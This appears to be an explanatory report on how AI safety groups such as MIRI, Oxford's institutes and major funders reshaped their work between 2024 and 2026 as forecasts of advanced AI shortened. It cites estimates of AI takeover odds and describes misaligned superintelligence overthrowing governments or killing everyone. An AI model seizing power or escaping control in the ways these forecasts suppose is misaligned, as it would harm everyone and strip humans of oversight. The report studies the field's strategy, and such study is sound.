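# How AI safety groups changed course when they expected less time, 2024 to 2026

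## What short timelines are and which organisations reacted to them

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing great harm, whether through misuse or through loss of human control. Some of this work happens inside AI companies, and much of the rest happens in charities, university institutes and campaign groups. Many of these outside groups changed course between 2024 and 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group known for mathematical research, turned to public communication and policy. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, narrowed its advice to one subject. Training programmes cut courses from months to days, and the field's largest funder multiplied its grants and made them faster. Most of these groups gave a similar reason, which was that they now expected very capable AI within a few years and much of their existing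 work would take longer than that. It is harder to establish whether this expectation drove each change, because the field's funding, political opportunities and confidence in its own research were all shifting in the same period.

### What the dates refer to

A "timeline" is an estimate of how long it will be until AI reaches a stated level of ability, and "short" means within a few years. The level most people have in mind is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work a person can. By April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, as *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, noted (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Funders tend to prefer the term "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.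 That definition depends on the AI's effects, so a system could lack many human skills and still qualify. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task.

These terms are loose enough that two people can agree about the future and still give different dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) lists six events that people put dates on: the arrival of a system with particular capabilities, an impact on the physical world, AI taking over AI research, the "point of no return" after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover, and everyone's death. A forecast's label is a poor guide to which event it concerns. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), for example, weighs the odds of full automation of AI research and development, despite its title.

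The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, tries to avoid confusion about what AGI means by tying each milestone to a choice a company would make. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the "Automated Coder" as arriving when an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The "Superhuman AI Researcher" arrives, roughly, when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. A later milestone, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", beats top experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected the automated researcher to arrive in 2027, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Their estimates of the chance that all desk work would be automated before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.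 A member of that team could therefore answer a question about when AGI will arrive with either "2027" or "quite possibly later", depending on which milestone "AGI" means.

Loss of human control is another separate event. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, gave figures for it in the same month. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he put the chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year at one in three, assuming no slowdown. He put the chance of an actual AI takeover in the coming year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. The two figures are consistent because a system able to seize power might not try to, or might fail. Someone who takes "timeline" to mean the arrival of AI that could overthrow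 a government will therefore name an earlier date than someone who takes it to mean the loss of control, even if both share Christiano's view in every detail.

Even when forecasters agree on the event, a quoted year may be either the most likely one or the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published, 2027 was their most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later, and many readers missed the difference. Forecasts also carry conditions. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the estimate in EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) holds only if AI companies fail to take proactive steps. Forecasts moved both earlier and later between 2024 and 2026, so the fair way to judge a plan is against the forecast its makers held when they made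 it.

### Who does the work and who pays for it

Many of the organisations grew out of effective altruism, a movement that formed around Oxford philosophers such as Toby Ord and William MacAskill in about 2010. Its members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or working time. The movement first focused on poverty in poor countries, but much of it later came to think that protecting the long-run future mattered more, and turned to AI for that reason.

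Research institutes employ people to think and write, and are funded mostly by large gifts. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford started in 2005 with a small part of the IT entrepreneur James Martin's donation of over £70 million to the university. The Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, opened in 2018 with £2 million from the funder Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private philanthropists, according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* entry. Open Philanthropy later recommended a further £2,395,000 towards its operating costs.

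Careers and training charities, generally funded by donors, help bring people into AI safety work. 80,000 Hours publishes career advice and also advises people individually. SPAR, a part-time remote programme, pairs participants with mentors on research projects. It offered more than 80 projects for autumn 2025, according to *EA Organization Updates* (2025).

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. When Good Ventures decided to leave a handful of sub-causes, it was news across the movement, even though the change affected less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking, according to *An update from Good Ventures*. Because so much money comes from one source, it can be hard to tell whether an organisation changed its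 own mind or followed its funder. Smaller funds pool donations from many people. One of them, the Long Term Future Fund, closed because its managers had decided to step back, as they explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. A Transformative AI Fund with much the same scope had already opened within the same organisation, so the names alone could give the impression that an urgent fund had replaced a long-term one.

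Policy and campaign groups try to change what governments and companies do. Some write briefings and draft legislation, and others, such as PauseAI, organise protests. They too depend on private donations, and they can redirect their staff within weeks, unlike a university institute with fixed-term contracts and doctoral students.

### Why a date changes the work

Each of these organisations has a theory of change, an account of how its work is meant to achieve its goal. A mathematical research group might expect a decade of basic theory to yield a way to build AI that reliably pursues its makers' goals, which companies will then adopt. A campaign group might expect six months of advertising and meetings to persuade enough legislators to pass a law. The payoff horizon is the time between starting the work and the point at which it can affect the outcome, which is ten years or more for the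 research and half a year for the campaign.

A shorter timeline lowers a long project's chance of finishing in time much more than a short project's. Suppose that each year, if the decisive kind of AI has not yet arrived, it has the same chance of arriving. If the median wait is twenty years, a ten-year research programme has a 71% chance of finishing before the AI arrives, and a six-month campaign has a 98% chance. If the median wait is three years, those chances fall to 10% and 89%.

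Shorter timelines raise the value that research must have, relative to a campaign, to be worth the same effort. If both would finish in time, the research has to be about 1.4 times as valuable as the campaign under the twenty-year forecast, and about nine times as valuable under the three-year forecast. An organisation can therefore have a reason to stop doing theory without changing its view of theory's merits. The campaign is still not necessarily the better choice, since it may finish on time and persuade nobody, while the research may produce something useful in its second year.

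### Telling a response from a coincidence

A change of course counts as a response to short timelines when the group gave that reason in its own words at about the time, the change followed a shortening of the group's forecasts, and staff or money moved. Each of these is weak evidence alone. Organisations have an incentive to cite urgency because it helps with fundraising. Timing proves little because forecasts were on many people's minds in this period and almost any decision was made around the time of some alarming news. Organisations also move staff for ordinary reasons, including running out of money.

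A change can also meet every criterion and still have had other causes, four of which come up repeatedly. First, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, politicians and journalists who had ignored AI risk began to take meetings about it, which made policy work more attractive whatever a group's timelines. Second, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that same month, ending the large-scale giving that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had planned for causes like AI safety. Some groups lost money they had counted on and had to cut programmes. The third cause is pessimism about the research, since a group that has concluded its technical approach will not work has reason to drop it even if it expects to have thirty more years. The fourth is new wealth. A funder whose donors have become richer will give more, and perhaps faster, even if its timelines have not changed.

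One can distinguish these causes by asking what the group would have done if it had expected AGI in 2050. A group short of money would still have made cuts, and one that had lost faith in its research would still have dropped it. Few organisations say publicly what they would have done, so most verdicts have to be a matter of degree.

### Two closures in Oxford

Two institutes that did slow, basic research closed as forecasts of AGI within a few years were becoming common, but the timing alone does not show that short timelines caused the closures. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Nick Bostrom and colleagues had done much to make AI risk an academic subject, closed on 16 April 2024. The Global Priorities Institute, which did foundational research in philosophy and economics, closed at the end of July 2025.

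The evidence suggests that the Future of Humanity Institute closed because of conflict with Oxford University rather than because of short timelines. Its closing statement blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Ough, gives the fullest account and describes a long quarrel about procedure. Staff calculated that getting one small grant into their account had required reading and writing 308 emails. The university was annoyed by trips without risk assessments and by a SIM card that nobody cancelled, and a former member of the institute wrote that it had suffered badly for being uncooperative. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its scholars programme, resigned in 2021 with a letter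 criticising the management of its director, Nick Bostrom. *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down* quotes Anders Sandberg, one of the institute's earliest researchers, comparing it to a fish that had grown too big for its hole.

A lack of money does not explain the closure well either. The freeze came about two years before FTX failed, and donors were still willing to give. One offered to pay for an expansion of the institute's COVID-19 forecasts, but the university's rules made the grant too difficult to accept. Further damage came in January 2023, when a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 was discovered. The university suspended him while it investigated, but he told Ough that it had denied any link with the closure and had said it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. In his eulogy at the pub, Ord called the institute's death "overdetermined".

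The faculty, not the researchers who worried about AI, decided to close the institute, and nothing suggests that the faculty had a view on when AGI would arrive. The researchers had spent the previous years looking for ways to keep going, including a transfer to the physics department. Ough's account does include one person's response to short timelines, but it came after the closure, when Bostrom thought that books take too long to write and that shorter projects suited the moment better.

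It is less clear whether short timelines contributed to the closure of the Global Priorities Institute. Its work took a very long time to produce results. For example, its closing statement lists a programme that sent young economists on to places such as Berkeley, Stanford and MIT, where a doctorate alone takes five or six years. Somebody who expected AGI by 2030 could have argued for closing the institute on those grounds. However, the statement gives no reason for the closure and describes many research areas with substantial room for further work. The institute had published new research agendas only eight months earlier. Its director was by then leaving for personal reasons, and funding had become tighter. These could explain the closure, but there is no proof that they do. Friction with the faculty is another possible cause, but in November 2024 Ough cited the institute as an example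 of one that had survived the philosophers' bureaucracy, and thought it more recognisable to academics than Bostrom's institute.

Without a statement from the people who decided to close the Global Priorities Institute, or a record of its staff and money moving to Forethought, this report does not count the closure as a response to short timelines. Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. It expects a century of progress to fit into a few years once AI can replace human researchers. MacAskill, who co-founded the institute, lists both organisations in *Nonprofits* and gives 2025 as the year the institute ended, but this shows only what he chose to work on.

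## What has been argued about matching work to the time left

The expected date of advanced AI affects whether a project can finish in time, how well anyone can target the work, how many other people will be working on the problem by then, and whether there is time to recruit and train more of them. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute had described most of these effects by 2015, when nearly everyone in the field thought AGI was probably decades away.

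### Direct work late, preparation early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord imagines a person who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the greatest danger, that mainstream researchers would have done her work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord calls this problem nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help, so an hour of work on a specific threat is worth more the closer in time it is to that threat.

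Other work is more valuable when done early. Changing a movement's direction matters more while most of its effort still lies ahead, and training helps in every later year in which someone uses the skill. Recruitment can compound because recruits bring in others, and Ord thought an hour spent on it early could well produce a hundred hours of labour later. He guessed, without a model, that specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much if done immediately. He also allowed for some early research, for instance to win the academic credibility that would attract more researchers.

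This advice depended on when human-level AI was expected to arrive. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave it an even chance of arriving by 2040, or by 2050 among leading AI researchers, which left roughly 25 to 35 years. Over that time he expected the best career advice to shift from recruitment and setting direction to building up flexible resources such as money and influence, and then to specialist technical work. Someone who accepted this reasoning and then cut their estimate to five years would have to skip most of the sequence. Ord's reasoning can therefore justify an abrupt change of activity when forecasts shorten, although he concluded in 2014 that most direct research should wait.

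### Why an unlikely early date can deserve more work

Ord's colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that uncertainty about when AI will arrive strengthens the case for some direct work now. Many people will have had time to prepare if it comes late, but only those already working on the problem will have had a chance to prepare if it comes early.

How much this matters depends on how quickly the returns to extra work diminish. Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) treats a problem as solved completely once the total work on it reaches a threshold, with anything less achieving nothing. When people don't know even the threshold's order of magnitude, he suggests spreading the probability evenly over a logarithmic scale. If the threshold lies between 1,000 and a million person-years, each doubling of the total work adds about ten percentage points to the chance of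 success. Doubling from 1,000 person-years takes another 1,000, but doubling from 64,000 takes another 64,000, so the value of one more person-year is proportional to one divided by the total. The relevant total is the one the field will have reached when the AI arrives, because an extra person-year makes a difference only if everyone else's work would have fallen just short.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used this rule to compare safety work aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at its arriving 20 to 70 years out. He multiplied three ratios:

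value of early-scenario work ÷ value of late-scenario work = (probability of early ÷ probability of late) × (relevance of today's work if early ÷ its relevance if late) × (total work done if late ÷ total work done if early)

Researchers at the institute guessed each ratio, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is about 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario came out roughly three times as valuable, even though that scenario was less than a quarter as likely. The guesses varied so much that the product ranges from about 0.12, using the lowest answer for every ratio, to about 150, using the highest.

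That calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, under which a field that is 1% larger today stays 1% larger for good. With logarithmic returns, 1% more work then adds the same amount to the chance of success whenever the deadline falls, so the comparison depends only on how likely each scenario is and how much work each problem has already received. Using the median guesses, late-scenario work came out about 1.5 times as valuable as early-scenario work. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two results and tentatively concluded that the field should give early scenarios more attention than it did. He also warned that the results depended heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. In a separate essay on whole fields of research, he noted that this assumption can fail near a field's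 beginning, which is roughly where AI safety was in 2015.

### An example with two possible dates

Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that AGI arrives in three years and a 0.7 probability that it arrives in fifteen, and the field does 1,000 person-years of work every year. The field will have done 3,000 person-years by the early date and 15,000 by the late one. A person-year aimed at the early date is then worth 0.3/3,000, and one aimed at the late date is worth 0.7/15,000. The first is worth 2.1 times as much, although the early date is less than half as likely. The table multiplies these values by 100,000 for readability and shows how they change under other assumptions.

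| Assumption | Value if aimed at AGI in 3 years | Value if aimed at AGI in 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| The field does 1,000 person-years of work every year | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| The field grows by 20% a year | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| No growth, and extra work is 0.3 times as effective in the early scenario | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| No growth, and the project takes five years to pay off | 0 | 4.7 |

Growth of 20% a year raises the totals to 3,640 and about 72,000 person-years, which widens the early date's lead to more than eightfold. This assumes that the growth would happen anyway. A recruiter who immediately and permanently makes the field 1% larger raises the chance of success by the same amount at either date, so only the probabilities matter, and they favour the late date by 0.7 to 0.3. A researcher may therefore have reason to focus on early scenarios and a recruiter on late ones, even if they share the same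 forecast.

Work done in a rush may also count for less. If AI companies racing towards AGI are only 0.3 times as likely to adopt a safety technique, the value of early-scenario work falls to 3.0 and the later date comes out ahead. This holds only if the discount applies to what happens to the results, or to the extra year alone. If haste made everybody's research 0.3 times as productive, the field's effective total would also fall, from 3,000 to 900 person-years, which would cancel out the discount. If the field grows by 20% a year, the early date stays ahead even with the discount, by about 2.5 to 1.0.

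A project that needs five years to have an effect achieves nothing in the early scenario unless someone else, or an AI system, can finish it. Without that help, its value is 4.7, compared with 14.7 for a quick project that would help at either date. The loss is much smaller for someone who thinks an early date is less likely. Under the forecast in Ord's *Broad timelines* (2026), for example, a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps 80% of its expected value.

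### Research that extra people cannot speed up

In this arithmetic, 180 people working for five years achieve as much as 36 people working for twenty-five. Theoretical research may not work like that, because some steps can't begin until earlier ones are finished. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought this put safety at a disadvantage. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013; FAI stands for "friendly AI"), he argued that safe AI would need more mathematics and insight, whereas developers could build unsafe AI by cobbling together many pieces and using more computing power. Adding people and money would then speed up the dangerous work more than the safety work.

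Nate Soares, who led the same institute, illustrated the problem with numbers in 2022. He imagined that making AGI safe required 1,000 person-years of research. People could do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consisted of four pieces that would each take 25 years, no matter how many people worked on them. If AGI was 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years would be fatal, even if doing so completed all 900 years of the parallel work. Soares thought 25 years might be optimistic. In his reading of the history of science, a field often builds on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation, trained in them, finds better ones, and safety research might have to go through this more than once.

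Soares was arguing against people who advanced AI capabilities on the grounds that better systems would give safety researchers something to study. His reasoning also applies to a safety group that expects only five more years. If the theory it needs takes 25 years of sequential work, hiring more theorists will not produce it in time. The group can move to work that many people can do in parallel, such as observing how existing models behave, or it can try to delay AGI. In 2022 Soares still wanted more people to work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals and agency are, though he was too pessimistic about it to want everyone to do so.

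Nobody has measured how much of safety research has to happen in sequence. Soares took his examples, such as general relativity, from theory, but engineering has often gone faster when more people joined, as it did in wartime. One reader replied to Yudkowsky that institutions such as peer review already let people divide up work that would otherwise be sequential. Christiano apparently rejects the claim that safety research is harder to divide than other AI research, according to an answer to the forum question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*. Ord had also considered long sequences a reason to start early, but he was least sure of this reason because the business examples he knew of lasted a couple of years at most.

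### How fast to spend

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) asked how quickly funders should spend their money. They imagined a single funder that controls all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year it divides the money between research, influence over AI developers, and savings, which at first grow by 20% a year. Research goes out of date slowly, but influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is when AGI arrives. As preparedness increases, the chance that things go well follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off.

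Cook and Corlouer found that the funder should usually spend between 5% and 35% of its capital each year. They estimated actual spending at no more than 3%. With a median AGI date of 2030, the best average rate for the rest of the decade was about 25% to 35%, depending on how hard they assumed safety to be. With a median of 2050, it was roughly 5% to 15%. At medium difficulty, the best schedule did 39% better than spending a constant 4% a year if the median was 2030, and 12% better if it was 2050.

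The S-shaped curve weakens the case for favouring whichever scenario will receive the least work. Under logarithmic returns, neglect always makes extra work more valuable, but on an S-shaped curve a scenario can be so neglected that a little more work hardly helps. Cook and Corlouer found one such case with a median date of 2030. They put the chance of success at 0.1% if AGI arrived that year, and the funder did best by saving much of its money in case AGI came later. They considered such cases unusual. They also found cases with a median of 2050 in which heavy early spending was best, because influence would soon fade or become expensive. Cotton-Barratt's rule similarly applies only once there is enough total work to make a solution plausible. If a solution requires at least 5,000 person-years, an extra year of work aimed at the three-year date in the example above would achieve nothing.

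The percentages deserve little trust. The model takes about 40 inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". He and Corlouer estimated the effective altruism movement's wealth at $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion was Bankman-Fried's, and FTX collapsed the following month. In their test, a funder that began with half as much money achieved only 69% as much. They also assumed that spending cannot change when AGI arrives, which excludes the main benefit of campaigning for a pause. The model also does not settle what to do about sequential research. The best rate of spending rose both when they made research highly sequential and when they made it easy to divide. They left the surprising sequential result for later work.

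### Whether early scenarios deserve extra weight

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, posed the question *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* He wrote that he and many colleagues were rethinking their priorities as their timelines shortened. He asked whether they should give short timelines more weight than their probability alone would justify, since safety might be more neglected if AGI came soon. One answer was that if AGI was far off, a war or another catastrophe might come first, which reduces the value of preparing for long timelines.

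A 2026 post on the blog Multiplier shows how much giving extra weight to earlier years can matter. It starts with an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that 15% of the importance of decisions about AI lies before 2029 and 40% after 2036. The author triples the weight of the years before 2029 and divides the weight of those after 2036 by three, which changes the shares to 44% and 13%. A two-year master's degree that makes someone 40% more effective in policy work is worthwhile under Greenblatt's estimate but not after the reweighting. The factors of three come from answers to a somewhat different question in an internal Coefficient Giving survey, and the author concedes that they may be "totally wrong".

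In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor challenged the assumption in Cotton-Barratt's formula that averting disaster is worth the same whenever AI arrives. They argued that the benefit of preventing an AI takeover also depends on how good the future would otherwise be. They think a handful of people are more likely to end up with extreme power if AI research is fully automated by 2027, and that China is more likely to lead if this happens only in 2045. They estimated that a future without a takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable if full automation came in 2035 than if it came in 2027, and 55% to 90% more valuable than if it came in 2045. Someone choosing between 2027 and 2035 should therefore favour 2027 only if they could reduce the risk of takeover at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in that scenario.

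An adjustment of this size would not reverse the result in the simplest version of the example above. Making success 1.5 times as valuable at the late date raises the late date's figure from 4.7 to 7.0, still below 10.0. MacAskill and Taylor had little confidence in their estimates and wrote that they could have ranked the short scenario highest on a different day.

MacAskill and Taylor's challenge to the idea that neglect gives work more leverage matters more in practice. Like Ord, they pointed out that a longer wait gives people time to build up money, skills and understanding, and noted that the effective altruism community had historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. How much this helps depends on what someone has to offer. They thought that experienced researchers and policymakers who could immediately start work on preventing a takeover probably did have the most leverage if AI came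 soon. But they thought funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well by the end of 2027, and so should plan for dates closer to 2035. For people trying to improve the future that follows if humans keep control, they tentatively recommended planning for dates around 2045, because humans are more likely to keep control if AI arrives later.

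## 2024: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turns from research to communication and policy

Soares's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had worked for years on the kind of theory that he thought might take another 25 years. In January 2024 it announced that it would probably put policy and public communication ahead of research, and that it wanted governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Its leaders said that too little time was left for the research to succeed. But they had lost confidence in their main research effort three years earlier, and lack of time was only part of the reason.

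### Research before the pivot

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. He assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. By about 2003 he had decided this was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. From 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in reasoning and in threats to humanity's survival. It then concentrated on agent foundations, which covers questions such as how an agent should make decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about. Its researchers hoped this theory would eventually let engineers understand an advanced AI well enough to direct it.

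According to a history on MIRI's website, the institute had already changed its research once, in 2017, when the money and progress in AI made its leaders more worried that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon. They added research directions that relied more on engineering and kept most of that work private. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the effort had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

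MIRI then scaled back. In 2021 and 2022 it gave both research programmes some support, looked for better plans, and published debates with alignment researchers elsewhere. Annual spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020, when the staff was at its largest, to $5.4 million in 2022. MIRI did not scale back for lack of money. The forum user Roko, who asked publicly what MIRI was doing, wrote that it had about $20 million in assets and 11 people on the payroll at the end of 2022.

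On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, ostensibly as a joke. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes the post's opening, where Yudkowsky called it obvious that humanity would not solve alignment "or even try very hard". MIRI had therefore lost most of its hope in research before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and well before MIRI found an alternative to research.

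### The strategy update of January 2024

Malo Bourgon, who had recently become chief executive, explained the new plan in MIRI's strategy update. Most of the change had happened during 2023. Until then, he wrote, MIRI had put much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement, because an agreement would obviously be hard to reach and enforce. MIRI came to favor an agreement for two reasons. It became less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of its staff had expected. It also found that people outside the field were more willing to listen than it had thought.

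In March 2023 Yudkowsky had called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs. According to Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week, and a reporter raised it at a White House press briefing. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That December Bourgon was one of sixteen people invited to a Senate forum on AI risk, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking each of them how likely a doomsday scenario was.

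Bourgon listed three objectives. The first was policy work to make the major governments more likely to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it from careless or malicious users. The second was to explain the danger to a broad audience, mainly to support the policy work. The third was research. MIRI would continue some alignment work, but Bourgon doubted that it would have time to succeed unless policy gave the field longer. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later. Bourgon thought this plan very unlikely to save anyone, but every other plan he knew of looked even less likely to.

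Some readers doubted that MIRI had the right people. It had hired for technical ability and interest in alignment, and one supporter of the new strategy pointed out that policy and outreach might need quite different skills. Another asked how confident Bourgon was that a foundational research organisation could make a difference in policy. A harsher critic predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would dissuade people from technical research.

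One of MIRI's own staff dissented in a footnote to the update, arguing that research would remain MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term and that this research should turn towards technical work regulators could use, such as safety standards. This person expected more from persuading decision-makers in AI companies than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

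Bourgon's comparison of unlikely plans only partly answers this. A small chance of political success can justify the change if research has an even smaller chance, but he gave no number for either. The comparison also leaves out any effect on researchers elsewhere, whose work might have been worth more than MIRI thought. No one seems to have measured how many people, if any, left or avoided technical work because of MIRI's pessimism.

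### How much depended on timelines

MIRI based its argument on claims about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive and how hard it would be to align. Its claim about timing was fairly moderate. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. The mean was 14.6 years, and one person said 52. Bourgon described AGI within a few years as a very real possibility and said that it no longer seemed likely to take 30 years or more.

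A year later, MIRI's range for when superintelligence might arrive was still wide. In a briefing that September, MIRI (2024) said it would be uncomfortable ruling out superintelligence within a year or two, and would be surprised if it was still several decades away. *The Problem* (MIRI, 2024), a fuller statement of MIRI's position, gives a similar range for AI more capable than any human, and says MIRI would be moderately surprised if that was still two decades away.

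MIRI was much more confident about the difficulty of alignment. Bourgon wrote that humanity seemed to understand far too little to align smarter-than-human systems, and that most of the field was avoiding the hard part. Soares and Yudkowsky thought that people should not attempt alignment at their current level of cognitive ability, but should first enhance human minds, for instance by copying them into computers, and leave the problem to the smarter minds that resulted. Anyone who believes this has a reason to want a halt whether AGI is five or fifty years away.

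The date matters more to someone who thinks existing researchers could succeed. Suppose they need the 25 years of sequential work in Soares's illustration, and that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives. With a median wait of nine years, the research has a 15% chance of finishing first. If the median date had been 2050, 27 years after MIRI's poll, that chance would have been 53%. That would have been a good reason to keep the theorists, but still terrible odds for people who expect everyone to die if the research comes too late.

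Many people who accepted MIRI's timelines would still have rejected a halt. One of the first people to comment on its communications strategy in May 2024 put the chance of doom this century below 20%, and believed that several people at MIRI put it above 80%. The commenter's main complaint was that MIRI argued informally and rarely made predictions that anyone could check before the disaster happened.

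Another reader defended MIRI by comparing its forecast to climate science, where people can predict the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather two months ahead. A third pointed out that climate forecasts for 2100 almost always come with forecasts for 2040 and 2070. Because MIRI was asking governments to shut down an industry, it seems fair to expect some intermediate predictions from it, though people can sometimes foresee an outcome without knowing the steps towards it. People who watched birds, for example, could guess that human flight was possible long before they could describe an aeroplane.

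On this evidence, MIRI concluded that the world needed a halt mainly because of the difficulty of alignment, and it began campaigning for one in 2023 largely because of the new public interest in AI. If it had expected AGI in 2050, MIRI would probably still have given up on its 2017 programme and might well have wanted a treaty, but it would have had less reason to part with its theorists.

### The theorists leave and a governance team arrives

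In June 2024 MIRI announced that its agent foundations researchers, including Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, were leaving to continue their work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky increasingly doubted that such research would produce significant results in the time available. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as a separately funded project under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both. MIRI attributed this change to a shortage of time more directly than any other change it made.

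The departure puzzled some of MIRI's readers. One asked why a group that wanted a pause to allow more time for solving certain problems would not want to keep sponsoring research on them. MIRI did keep a small amount of alignment research in-house, and was still supporting some at the end of 2025. The wider dispute over whether agent foundations was worth continuing went on after the team left.

Most of MIRI's new research was on technical governance, meaning technical ways for governments to enforce AI rules or treaties. The new team started with two people, Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and Stewart wrote in April 2024 that MIRI hoped to have five to eight by the end of the year. The team planned to look for limitations in AI companies' own safety policies, research alternative standards, respond to official consultations and advise policymakers. This was close to what the dissenting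 footnote had recommended, although MIRI wanted the work to support a halt.

### Asking for a worldwide halt

In May 2024, a month before the theorists left, MIRI's communications manager, Gretta Duleba, set out the communications team's strategy. Its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems, the most advanced ones, worldwide. She worried that the usual political process would weaken legislation into ineffective compromises. She thought policymakers would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned AI smarter than humans would kill everyone, including their own children.

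MIRI's main audience was therefore policymakers and their staff. It also wanted to reach their advisers, particularly those with a background in national security. The general public was another audience, because elected politicians want to please voters. Duleba did not expect to persuade a large majority of recognised AI experts and did not think this was necessary. But she wanted to keep arguing with very technical audiences, because only they could hold MIRI to a high standard.

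Several people had told her that MIRI should avoid sounding strange, conserve its credibility and ask only for things that politicians already considered reasonable. She rejected this advice because many other organisations were already taking the pragmatic approach, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but softened the message in public. She also thought that audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them, and that only the full message could motivate measures as drastic as MIRI wanted. She accepted that people might discount MIRI or stop inviting it in the short term, and that MIRI, being new to politics, was probably making some mistakes.

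MIRI would begin with material that should stay useful for years, including a new website and a short book for general readers, and add faster responses to the news as the team grew. It would not organise protests or build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because other groups were doing both and neither suited its strengths. It also would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous, because his limited time and energy were already restricting what MIRI could do, and it hoped to find another spokesperson.

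Little of MIRI's new communication and policy work was visible by the end of the year. When MIRI published a status update in December 2024, a reader complained that it contained barely any details of what MIRI had done, and asked why donors should prefer it to other groups. A member of the communications team conceded that the post lacked detail and said that much of the year had gone into hiring, setting up teams and moving to a larger office. Donors could reasonably wait another year before deciding whether to give.

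MIRI took more than two years to get from its first *TIME* article to its main product, although communication is supposed to produce results faster than theory. An organisation that expected AGI in three years would have used most of that time on the change. MIRI's median was nine years, so the delay took up a smaller share of the time it expected to have.

### The book

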